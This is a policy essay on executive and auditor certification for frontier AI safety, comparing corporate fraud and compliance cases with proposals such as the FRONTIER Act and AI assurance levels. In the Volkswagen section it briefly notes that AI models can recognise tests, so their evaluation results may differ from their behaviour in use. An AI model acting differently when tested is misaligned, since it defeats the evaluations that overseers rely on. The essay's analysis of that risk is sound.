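An AI process certificate would overlap less with existing law than the certificates at HealthSouth did. If a company fails to run a biology evaluation that its framework requires, the company may violate SB 53, but no individual does. A false certificate could then be the only basis for a case against an executive, whereas at HealthSouth false certification was one of 36 counts.

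### Whether investors reacted

A certificate might be useful even if nobody enforces it, because readers might learn something from an officer's willingness to sign. This could be tested after 27 June 2002, when the SEC required the chief executives and chief financial officers of 688 large companies to certify their earnings figures by 14 August.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem used the order for an event study in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* An event study compares a company's share return around a particular date with the return expected from the wider market's performance. They found that certification was a "non-event" for the companies that certified, and that the deadline was also a non-event for the companies that missed it. Florida State University (2007) quoted Haslem's explanation: "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

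*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and found positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose officers certified. The paper's explanation is that the sworn statements made the accounts more credible. When two studies of one event disagree like this, the effect is probably absent or so small that the result depends on the choice of method.

Neither result applies directly to AI. Investors in 2002 already had audited accounts, years of past results and professional analysts. A hospital buying an AI system knows much less about its supplier's evaluations, so it could learn more from a certificate, or trust it more than it should. The studies also measure only whether the certificates gave investors new information, not whether they made executives more careful. A certificate can also raise a share price by misleading investors. Scrushy's August certificate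 is dated the day of the SEC's deadline, and any investor who paid more for HealthSouth shares because of it was relying on false accounts.

### New York's annual cybersecurity certificate

The closest working equivalent of the specimen process certificate is probably one that banks, insurers and other financial companies file with the New York State Department of Financial Services. The department's cybersecurity rules, known as Part 500, require each company to certify every April that it materially complied during the previous calendar year. Amendments made in 2023 require both the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer to sign. A company that did not materially comply must file an acknowledgement of that instead, so signers who cannot honestly certify compliance have an alternative to refusing to sign.

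The rule, quoted in Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*, requires the certificate to rest on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate such material compliance". The company must keep this material for five years, so an investigator can ask to see it. If the company has none, it has broken the rule whether or not its computers were secure.

The department has penalised companies for certificates it considered false. Two insurers, First Unum and Paul Revere, paid $1.8 million after incidents involving multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. First Unum had installed it by the time of a second incident, but a configuration error let more people bypass it than the company intended. Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities take your annual certifications seriously* says many people at large organisations would not find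 such mistakes unreasonable. The department objected to First Unum having certified compliance.

In August 2025, Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator, agreed to pay $2 million after a data breach. Compliance Hub, an industry site, reports that Healthplex had filed certificates of compliance for several years while it was not complying. According to Pillsbury's *NYDFS Penalty Cybersecurity Regs*, an attacker used a phishing email to get into an employee's account and reach the private data of tens of thousands of consumers. Healthplex had moved its email to a new system without checking that multi-factor authentication still worked fully. National Law Review notes that the company took more than four months to report the incident, when the rules allow 72 hours.

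Not every Part 500 penalty is for a false certificate. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) concerns Order Express, whose penalty was at least 3.3% of its annual revenue. Delta Dental settled for $2.25 million in 2026 without admitting or denying NYDFS's findings, and Pillsbury reports that the company may not recover the money from an insurer. A penalty of 3.3% of annual revenue would be $16.5 million for the smallest developer subject to SB 53's penalties, far above the Act's cap of $1 million per violation.

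The First Unum and Healthplex settlements show that a state can enforce a process certificate without examining what an executive knew. The regulator compares the certificate with the company's systems, and the company settles. First Unum's signer may have been honest. The weakness is that the companies paid the penalties, so an executive who signed carelessly lost nothing directly.

In both cases, a break-in also gave investigators a reason to compare the company's authentication settings with its certificate. A company with the same faulty settings and no break-in might have gone on certifying for years. For an AI developer, the equivalent trigger would be an accident like the one at Hugging Face. If a developer skipped an evaluation and no accident followed, the omission could easily stay hidden.

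### The SolarWinds security statement

SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, told customers in a security statement on its website that it enforced complex passwords and gave staff only the access they needed. After hackers compromised one of its products in a major attack that came to light in December 2020, the SEC sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It alleged that the company's practices had fallen well short of the statement and that Brown had reason to know it.

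In July 2024 a federal judge threw out most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, but let the claims over the company's security statement proceed. Mondaq's *SEC dismisses cyber disclosure case against SolarWinds and CISO* explains what happened to each part.

| The SEC's claim | Ruling in July 2024 |
| --- | --- |
| The security statement was false, and Brown had the state of mind that fraud requires | Could proceed |
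| Brown took part in a fraudulent scheme by spreading and promoting the statement | Could proceed |
| Other public statements before the attack were misleading | Dismissed as puffery, meaning sales talk too vague to mislead |
| The company's reports to investors in December 2020 were misleading | Dismissed |
| The company lacked proper internal accounting controls and disclosure controls | Dismissed |

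The ruling supports the earlier point that a defendant can dismiss general reassurance as sales talk more easily than a specific claim about process. But "our model is safe" would be harder to dismiss in a formal certificate than in an advertisement.

The judge also did not accept cybersecurity controls as internal *accounting* controls. Checks on a model's dangerous capabilities are even further from accounting. Existing duties to maintain financial controls therefore probably don't extend to AI safety, and a legislature that wants executives to certify safety controls will need to write that duty into law.

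At this stage, however, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would break the law. The SEC never had to prove these. In July 2025 the parties told the court that they had agreed a settlement in principle, but they never finalised it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently, on the sole condition that the defendants give up any claims against the government over the litigation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives "the exercise of its discretion" as the only reason.

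The dismissal did not establish that the security statement was accurate. The same article attributes it to a change in enforcement policy. If that is right, the case shows the risk of relying on a single regulator, because a precise claim with evidence against it can go unpunished when new officials have other priorities.

### The indictment of Danielle Hillmer

The Justice Department took a harder line three weeks later, announcing that a grand jury had indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former manager at a Virginia contractor (*Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme*, 2025). She is charged with major government fraud, two counts of wire fraud and two counts of obstructing federal audits. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Cloud Fraud Former Federal Contractor Manager Hit With DOJ Indictment* (2025) gives the maximum sentence as 20 years.

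Between March 2020 and November 2021, Hillmer oversaw security assessments and monitoring for a cloud platform that her employer sold to the US Army and other agencies, according to Wilson Sonsini's *DOJ Indicts Former Senior Manager of Federal Contractor over Alleged Misrepresentations* (2026). Federal agencies may use such a platform only if it has the controls on a standard list, which is longer for more sensitive data. Hillmer allegedly claimed falsely that the platform met the "High" baseline and two demanding Defense Department levels.

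Her alleged claims resemble the process certificate more than the safety certificate. She was vouching that the platform had particular protections, each of which an inspector could check, rather than that nobody could break into it. An AI manager who told the government that every filter required by the framework was running would be making the same sort of claim.

The obstruction counts in the indictment allege that she concealed the platform's deficiencies from auditors, which would be a separate crime from making the original claim. A law that requires outside audits therefore gives prosecutors a second way to charge a dishonest manager. It is often easier to prove that someone hid a missing control from an assessor than to prove what they believed when they signed a form.

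ProPublica still described the conduct as alleged in March 2026, and there appears to have been no verdict since. The case is evidence that prosecutors will charge an individual over a claim about controls, but it does not yet show that they can win a conviction.

### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Before selling a model in the United States, a carmaker must show the Environmental Protection Agency that the model meets emissions limits. This is a substantive claim about the product, but regulators have set both the limits and how emissions are measured, so nobody has to debate how much nitrogen oxide is reasonable.

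Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official test because their software reduced emissions whenever it detected the test. In normal driving they emitted up to 30 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to DW's *VW exec receives seven-year prison sentence*. The company admitted in 2015 that it had put the software in about 11 million cars, about 600,000 of them in the United States.

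Two Volkswagen employees went to prison in the US. Oliver Schmidt had run the company's US environment and engineering office and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Pleads Guilty in Connection With Conspiracy*, had been a senior aide to its head of engine development. He pleaded guilty to violating the Clean Air Act and to a conspiracy that included defrauding the United States. A judge sentenced him to 84 months in prison and ordered him to pay $400,000, according to a later release from the department, *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*. James Liang, an engineer, received 40 months and a $200,000 fine, and appealed.

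The Volkswagen case shows that false claims can be punished when they can be checked by measurement, but the fixed test did not expose the fraud, because the cars had passed it. Someone had to measure the cars under other conditions, and the hidden software then showed that the difference between the results was deliberate. As described earlier, AI models can also recognise tests, sometimes without being designed to. A gap between a model's test results and its behaviour in use would therefore be much weaker evidence of a lie than it was at Volkswagen. Investigators would need proof that the developer had caused the gap or known about it.

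### Peanut Corporation of America

Food companies often send customers a certificate of analysis with a shipment, reporting what a laboratory found in it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Peanut Company President Receives Largest Criminal Sentence in Food Safety Case* describes how Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, his brother Michael and two plant managers fabricated such certificates. Some of the certificates stated that a shipment was free of salmonella when no laboratory had tested it, or when a test had come back positive.

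Prosecutors could compare each certificate with the laboratory's records. They also had much less trouble than the HealthSouth prosecutors in proving that defendants knew the certificates were false, since a person could hardly invent a test result by mistake.

Peanut Corp.'s products had caused a salmonella outbreak linked to nine deaths. Prosecutors charged the defendants with defrauding customers, not with killing or sickening anyone, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former peanut exec gets 28 years in prison for salmonella outbreak*. The government therefore did not have to prove which product had caused which death. Stewart Parnell received 28 years and Michael Parnell 20. Mary Wilkerson, the quality manager, received five years for obstruction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Peanut Corp. Chief Gets 28 Years for Salmonella Outbreak* (2015).

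The same approach would help in an AI case. In the earlier example, where a model helped a group make a pathogen, the prosecutor struggled to show that the risk had been unreasonable before the disaster. If the company had also sent customers an invented evaluation report, the prosecutor could charge that lie as fraud without addressing the size of the risk.

A certificate of analysis covers less than a claim that a company's food is safe. It gives a laboratory's result for a named hazard in a particular shipment. It contains both a substantive claim about the shipment and a process claim that the laboratory tested it, so a certificate for clean peanuts is still false if the laboratory never ran the test.

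### What the outcomes turned on

The two cases that sent people to prison involved substantive claims, so prosecution is not limited to process claims. In both, a measurement determined whether the claims were true, and the evidence showed that the defendants knew of the deception. HealthSouth's accounts could also be checked against an agreed standard, but the jury was not persuaded that Scrushy knew they were false. His certificate also said that the company had complied with its reporting duties, and the prosecution failed on that claim too.

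The enforcement record for process claims is thinner than the argument for them might suggest. New York has collected money from companies, but the SolarWinds case ended without a trial and Hillmer's has produced no known verdict. A skipped evaluation still seems easier to prove than an unreasonable risk, though none of these cases produced a conviction that confirms it.

The pattern may also partly reflect which cases prosecutors choose. They would rather prove that a laboratory report is false than argue about probabilities, so the successful cases were always likely to involve measurements and documents. *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) examines trials from several major scandals and concludes that judges and juries have often rejected the government's most important cases even when the proof was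 strong.

Company size probably matters too. Parnell ran a small company and took part in the fabrication himself, while Schmidt and Liang worked below the top of a very large one. The SEC's certificate cases have also mostly involved small companies. The chief executive of a large AI developer is more like Scrushy, with several layers of staff between her and the evidence. To convict her, a prosecutor would need proof that she was shown the truth before she signed. New York's requirement to keep the documents behind a certificate is one of the few rules in these cases that might provide that proof.

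## Certificates that combine process and safety claims

Either specimen certificate can be supplemented. An officer could give an opinion about safety and attach the evidence, certify compliance and list the lapses, or leave the safety question to someone outside the company. The table compares five designs.

| Design | Falsifiability | Honesty | Prosecutability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety opinion that discloses its basis and any dissent | Poor for the opinion, good for the facts behind it | Good, because readers can see how strong the support is | Good if the signer hid a dissent she knew about |
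| Bounded claim about a named test result | Very good | Good, unless the company presents it as proof of general safety | Good if the signer had seen a worse result |
| Process certificate that lists exceptions | Good | Very good, because an officer can sign truthfully after a lapse | Good if the signer left out a lapse she knew about |
| Claim that the framework itself is adequate | Poor, unless the law sets a standard | Doubtful, because the company is judging its own rules | Poor, for the same reason as the safety certificate |
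| Separate signatures for process and adequacy | Good for process, dependent on the standard for adequacy | Good if each signer has examined what he or she vouches for | Good for process, poor for adequacy |

### Reasons, results and exceptions

The invented chief executive who consulted five experts about Model M signed a bare statement that its risk was not unreasonable. She could have signed this instead:

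> I believe that Model M poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. I consulted five outside experts. Three put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 a year. Two put it at about 1 in 50 and advised against release. I attach all five reports.

Her opinion is still as hard to refute, but a sixth report missing from the file would show that she had misstated its basis. A regulator would also have learned about the disagreement before the 80 deaths in that example. But she chooses whom to consult, so if she expects a particular biologist to object, she can avoid having to disclose his dissent by not asking him. To get dissent disclosed, a law therefore has to name the people she must ask, such as the leader of each evaluation team.

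For a bounded claim, an officer is safer certifying the test result than the failure rate. An officer who certifies "fewer than 1 in 1,000" after 3,000 clean trials could honestly be wrong through bad luck. The statement "evaluator E sent 3,000 requests and recorded no failures" is true whatever the underlying rate, and readers can draw their own conclusions from it.

A list of exceptions helps an officer whose company has broken its own rules. New York's cybersecurity rules already give signers a similar option. The chief executive who released Model M without its biology trial could have signed the process certificate without lying by adding the words "except that we released Model M before the required trial".

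Listing the lapse would also have been an admission that the company had breached SB 53, so companies would be tempted to leave doubtful cases off the list. A legislature could reduce the penalty for self-reported lapses but shouldn't remove it, because a company could then skip any evaluation without penalty by reporting the lapse.

The list could include disputed interpretations of the company's framework as well as lapses. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, an officer could have written that the company interpreted its framework as requiring misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. Critics could still have called that interpretation wrong, but they would not have had to discover it themselves.

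An officer might also certify that "our framework, if followed, keeps the risk from our models at an acceptable level". If she signs this together with the process certificate, she makes the same claim as the specimen safety certificate, because the two statements together imply that the risk is acceptable. Someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Splitting the claim makes it easier to see which half is weak. Suppose a reader is 95% sure that the company followed its framework but only 60% sure that the framework is adequate. The reader can't be more than 60% sure that both are true, however good the evidence of compliance becomes.

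### The signatures in the FRONTIER Act

The fullest example of separate signatures is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. (Its prospects are uncertain. Democrats have since won both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the shape of the coming effort on AI policy as unclear.)

The bill imposes more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must have an annual audit of its compliance with its framework. A "very large" developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must have the same audit and also hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to assess whether its precautions are good enough.

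| Signer | When | What the signer vouches for | Sanction in the bill for a deliberate falsehood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead auditor | Every year | The results of the audit, including whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework | None aimed at the auditor |
| IVO's lead partner, in the assessment report | At least every six months | The report is accurate and omits nothing material, and the IVO was qualified, free of conflicts and followed the rules | Loss of the IVO's licence |
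| IVO's lead partner, in a later opinion | Within seven days of the developer's reply to the report | Whether the developer's corrective actions are adequate | Loss of the IVO's licence |
| The developer's own officers | Never | Nothing | None |

The auditor attests to much the same claims as those in the specimen process certificate, with a list of exceptions added. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation from the framework. The developer must give the auditor access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work, and can't make payment depend on the result.

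In the assessment report, the IVO's lead partner certifies the quality of the report, not the safety of the model. The certificate could be true even if the report concluded that the developer's safeguards were poor. But if the report concludes that they are good, the signature also implies that the partner does not disagree, because a partner who did could hardly call the report accurate.

The later opinion is the closest thing in the bill to a signed safety claim. After an assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the IVO's recommendations. The lead partner then signs a professional judgement on whether those actions are enough to ensure what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The partner may therefore be judging work the developer hasn't started. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a new report within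 seven days if the IVO finds that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate.

An unfavourable opinion has little direct effect. The developer must file it with the Department of Commerce and publish a redacted version of the assessment, but the bill does not appear to require the developer to reach an acceptable level or carry out the recommendations. The department's regulations must cover when corrective action is required, so they might add such a duty. Otherwise, the government can intervene only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's only criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison, is for willfully violating the emergency order that could follow such a finding.

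The bill also gives the IVO mixed incentives. Commerce must revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO verified turns out to have lacked acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This punishes sincere mistakes and encourages an IVO to list every conceivable deficiency. But the IVO is immune from lawsuits over catastrophic losses, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. If an IVO lied about a developer's security, and a cyberattack then caused $5 billion of damage without hurting anyone, the victims could not sue the IVO for their losses.

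Existing law could still apply to an assessor who lies. The IVO sends its report directly to the Department of Commerce, so section 1001, the federal offence of making false statements, should apply. The offence applies less clearly to the auditor, because the developer receives the audit report and passes on a redacted copy.

The auditor has to assess whether the company has put senior people in charge of its framework and given them real authority, but no clause requires those people to sign anything. The bill might also stop states from requiring a signature, because it bars them from imposing new duties on developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. A state law that made a chief executive certify compliance with a safety framework would probably impose such a duty.

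### What counts as acceptable

The bill tries to define acceptable risk, which AI developers have avoided doing. Under its definition, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this the benchmark for the IVO's assessment. This benchmark covers risks from a model's development and internal use as well as its release, so it is broader than the phrase "as deployed" in the specimen safety certificate.

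Some invented figures show how the definition might work. Suppose people expect Model M to bring benefits worth $60 billion a year, and a catastrophe would do harm worth $2 trillion, counting lives as well as property. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the chance of a catastrophe is below 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3% a year. In the earlier notation, the bill sets *t*, the highest acceptable chance, at the benefits divided by the harm.

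That limit is so generous that even the two dissenting experts' figure for Model M, 1 in 50 a year, would satisfy the definition. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. If the developer persuaded its assessor that the benefits were $120 billion, the limit would rise to 6%, although the danger had not changed.

The definition compares total benefits with total risk, so it can excuse a developer that leaves out a cheap precaution. Suppose a filter costing $10 million a year would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, reducing the expected harm by $20 billion a year. Mitigation would still be acceptable without the filter, because the benefits of $60 billion already exceed the expected harm of $40 billion. The court in the 1932 tugboat case looked instead at what one more precaution would have cost, and that approach would almost certainly require the filter. A better definition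 would also compare the cost of each additional precaution with the harm it would prevent.

The definition also leaves a lot for the IVO to decide, including the period and the value of a life. Licence applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, which Commerce must find adequate. Two licensed IVOs could use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about the same developer, and both lead partners could be sincere. Commerce could prevent some of these disagreements through its minimum requirements for assessments.

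Even so, a formula is better than the word "unreasonable". If an assessor has to write down estimates of the benefits, the harm and the probability, critics can challenge each figure, and a prosecutor could compare the figures with the assessor's private notes.

### How much an audit can establish

A signature on an audit means little unless readers know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe thoroughness, and recommend that every audit report state its level.

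| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion the auditor could draw | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing one system, with some internal information | The auditor found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
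| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work across the company, with internal records, interviews and repeated evaluations | The auditor reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, with full access to all models and decisions | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
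| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, with unannounced inspections | The company is complying with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks | Wholly new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 audit would do little to support the process certificate, because the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. In the example, the head of safety told the chief executive that the company had run all five evaluations. The auditor would probably have heard the same story and believed it.

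An AAL-2 auditor might have caught the lie. An auditor who picked two of the five evaluations at random to reproduce would have had a 40% chance of picking the missing one. Checking all five would almost certainly have exposed the lie, at least if the company hadn't forged the records. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor's signature adds much to a process certificate, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

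The example conclusions are all about what the company did or what a particular test found, not whether a model is safe. Higher levels make it harder for the company to deceive the auditor, but they don't set how much risk is acceptable, so an AAL-4 auditor could be nearly certain that a company was following a bad framework.

The scope of the audit matters as much as its level. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", where auditors examine a well-behaved public product while the company uses a riskier model internally. An auditor's favourable report on Model M could be accurate and still mislead readers about the company.

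Very uncertain estimates put the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company with $5 billion of revenue, and expertise is probably a tighter constraint than money. There is also evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings, which supports requiring a personal signature, as the FRONTIER Act does.

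The bill does not require auditors to state an assurance level. The IVO has to describe its methods and any limits on its access, so a specialist could roughly judge how thorough it was, but a hospital administrator could not. A stated level would be easy to add.

### Who should judge adequacy

Most participants in this debate accept that outsiders can check whether a company followed its framework, but they disagree about who should decide whether the framework is good enough.

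Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the government should decide whether a developer's framework is adequate. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* separates "compliance assurance", which covers whether a developer follows its framework, from "adequacy assurance", which covers whether the framework meets federal minimum standards. Private assessors could eventually take over much of the compliance assurance, but the government would never delegate adequacy assurance. The government would do both at the start, because ARI sees no healthy market in private assessors.

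ARI also addresses the assessors' incentives. The regulator would pay assessors from a fund financed by developers' fees, and no assessor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. ARI would allow assessors some protection from lawsuits while the government examined the same risks itself, but not once the public depended mainly on the assessors' work. Both points are reasonable criticisms of the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer chooses and hires its own IVO, and the IVO has immunity from the start. ARI would also make each developer name an officer responsible for its framework. That officer would be an obvious person to sign the process certificate.

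In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, similarly asked Congress to have the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. They did not say who should certify that a company had met the standards.

The FRONTIER Act goes part of the way towards this. It would require the Commerce Department to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, but it only says that these must address a list of topics, such as risk thresholds and cybersecurity. The department could set real limits on risk or just require developers to write something on each topic.

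In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for a decision before each release on whether the model is safe enough for the public. He points out that the FRONTIER Act does not require one. An IVO assesses the developer at least twice a year, so a company could release a new model the day after one report and wait up to six months for the next, unless the government ordered an earlier assessment or the IVO decided that its previous findings no longer held.

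Sexton would accept either a government body or licensed IVOs as the judge, but he sees problems with both. Assessors who depend on developers for their income might approve everything, and officials might decide for political reasons. In June 2026, the government effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after another company reported a way around its safeguards. Sexton writes that the government issued the order without a systematic evaluation and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. He also writes that deeming a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", which is a good argument for wording such a decision as an opinion with reasons.

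OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the bill's requirement for independent assessors in September, though the company did not endorse the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI's own proposal from June would have a government body evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but the company would make the final decision. The company could also release a model without penalty if the government missed its deadline. An official could therefore sign a statement that a model was too dangerous, and the company could still release it.

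In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's June proposal, Khan (2026) argues that there is no meaningful pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI, and no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development. Her critique came a month before the FRONTIER Act, but the bill depends on much the same expertise and measures. Brundage and colleagues, who favour private auditing, also acknowledge that it lacks universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria.

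Khan suggests the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers. Two reports a year on each would make ten, which does not obviously require a new industry. At $1 million each, they would cost $10 million, two-thirds of the $15 million figure Sexton gives for the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center already has other work, so Congress would have to provide more money. But government assessors would face the same lack of measurement methods.

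She also warns Congress against overriding state laws before a federal system works. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because it sets no delay for the clause that limits state laws. The first audits are due a year after enactment, and the first IVO assessments are due at least a year after Commerce licenses an IVO. States might therefore be unable to act for a time before anyone signs the federal reports.

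ARI's division seems the best basis for a signed document. How much risk the public should bear is a political choice, and a private firm that a developer pays is poorly placed to make it. A trained assessor can check whether a company meets a written standard and sign a statement of the result. But this only works if the standard limits the risk rather than just listing topics to cover.

### One certificate with several signers

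The two specimen certificates can be combined into a single document. Like the specimens, this version is an illustration, and no legislature has proposed it. Its sentences would share a set of schedules, which the company would file with the regulator and publish with redactions.

| Sentence | Signer | Liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Schedule 1 gives every version of the company's framework in force in 2026, with dates." | Chief executive | Criminal, if she knew it was false |
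| "The company followed those versions in all material respects, and ran and disclosed the evaluations they require, except for the lapses and disputed readings in Schedule 2." | Chief executive | Criminal, if she knew it was false |
| "Schedule 3 gives the result of every evaluation for catastrophic risk that the company ran or commissioned in 2026, and every written objection to a release from the staff who assessed the model." | Chief executive | Criminal, if she knew it was false |
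| "Before signing, I took the steps in Schedule 4 to check these statements." | Chief executive | Criminal, if she knew it was false |
| "I believe that Model M, in training, testing and use, poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Schedule 5 gives my estimate of the yearly risk, my reasons and the main evidence against my view." | Chief executive | Civil only, with a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith |
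| "The company will complete the overdue work in Schedule 2 by the dates shown there." | Chief executive, for the company | Civil only, if the company breaks the promise |
| "I sent 3,000 requests from my private biology test to version 3 of Model M, and recorded no prohibited help." | Outside evaluator | The evaluator's own |
| "The company substantially complied with its framework, except as I describe in my report. I worked at assurance level AAL-2." | Outside auditor | The auditor's own |
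| "The framework meets every federal minimum standard now in force." Or: "It fails to meet the standards I list." | Government examiner | Under the rules for public officials |
| "In my professional judgement, the company's safeguards reach the level of protection that the law requires." Or: "They do not." | Licensed assessor | The assessor's own |

The chief executive faces a criminal penalty only for statements about documents, events and her own conduct, all of which she can check before she signs. The certificate's third sentence covers every evaluation for catastrophic risk, not only the alarming ones, because she could dispute what "alarming" meant. It would catch a company that runs an extra test, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the system card.

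The executive's opinion about Model M carries only civil liability, so she can give an honest number without fearing prosecution if the model later contributes to a disaster. The law would have to state this exemption expressly, because otherwise section 1001 would apply to the whole document as soon as she filed it with a federal agency.

A legislature could defensibly exempt all opinions or only those the signer really held. Under the broader exemption, the chief executive who told her co-founder that the model was "going to get people killed" would escape prosecution for claiming to believe the opposite. The narrower one would keep that lie a crime, but sincere executives would then face a criminal investigation of their private messages after any disaster, which would again pressure them to be vague.

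The outside signers should face the same criminal penalty as the chief executive for knowingly making a false factual statement. The auditor and licensed assessor should also be open to lawsuits for careless work, as ARI suggests. The outside signers' opinions should expire the same way bounded claims do.

The strongest objection is that the criminal penalties apply to the less important statements. The public mainly wants to know whether Model M is too dangerous to use, and on that question the chief executive faces only civil liability and the assessor offers a professional judgement. Suppose the chief executive accurately reports every evaluation and every lapse, and sincerely believes the risk is reasonable. The assessor writes that the safeguards are inadequate, but the company releases the model anyway, and thousands of people die. Every statement in the document could be true or sincerely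 held, and each signatory could still say that someone else was responsible for safety, which is the kind of evasion Sarbanes-Oxley certificates were supposed to prevent.

Harsher penalties for the safety opinion would not solve this, because the chief executive in the example was sincere. The document would at least have put the assessor's warning in front of the regulator before the release. To make the warning effective, a legislature would have to bar the company from releasing the model until the assessor withdrew the warning or the regulator overruled it. This would be a licensing system, and it would need an assessor the public could trust and a standard precise enough to justify stopping a release.
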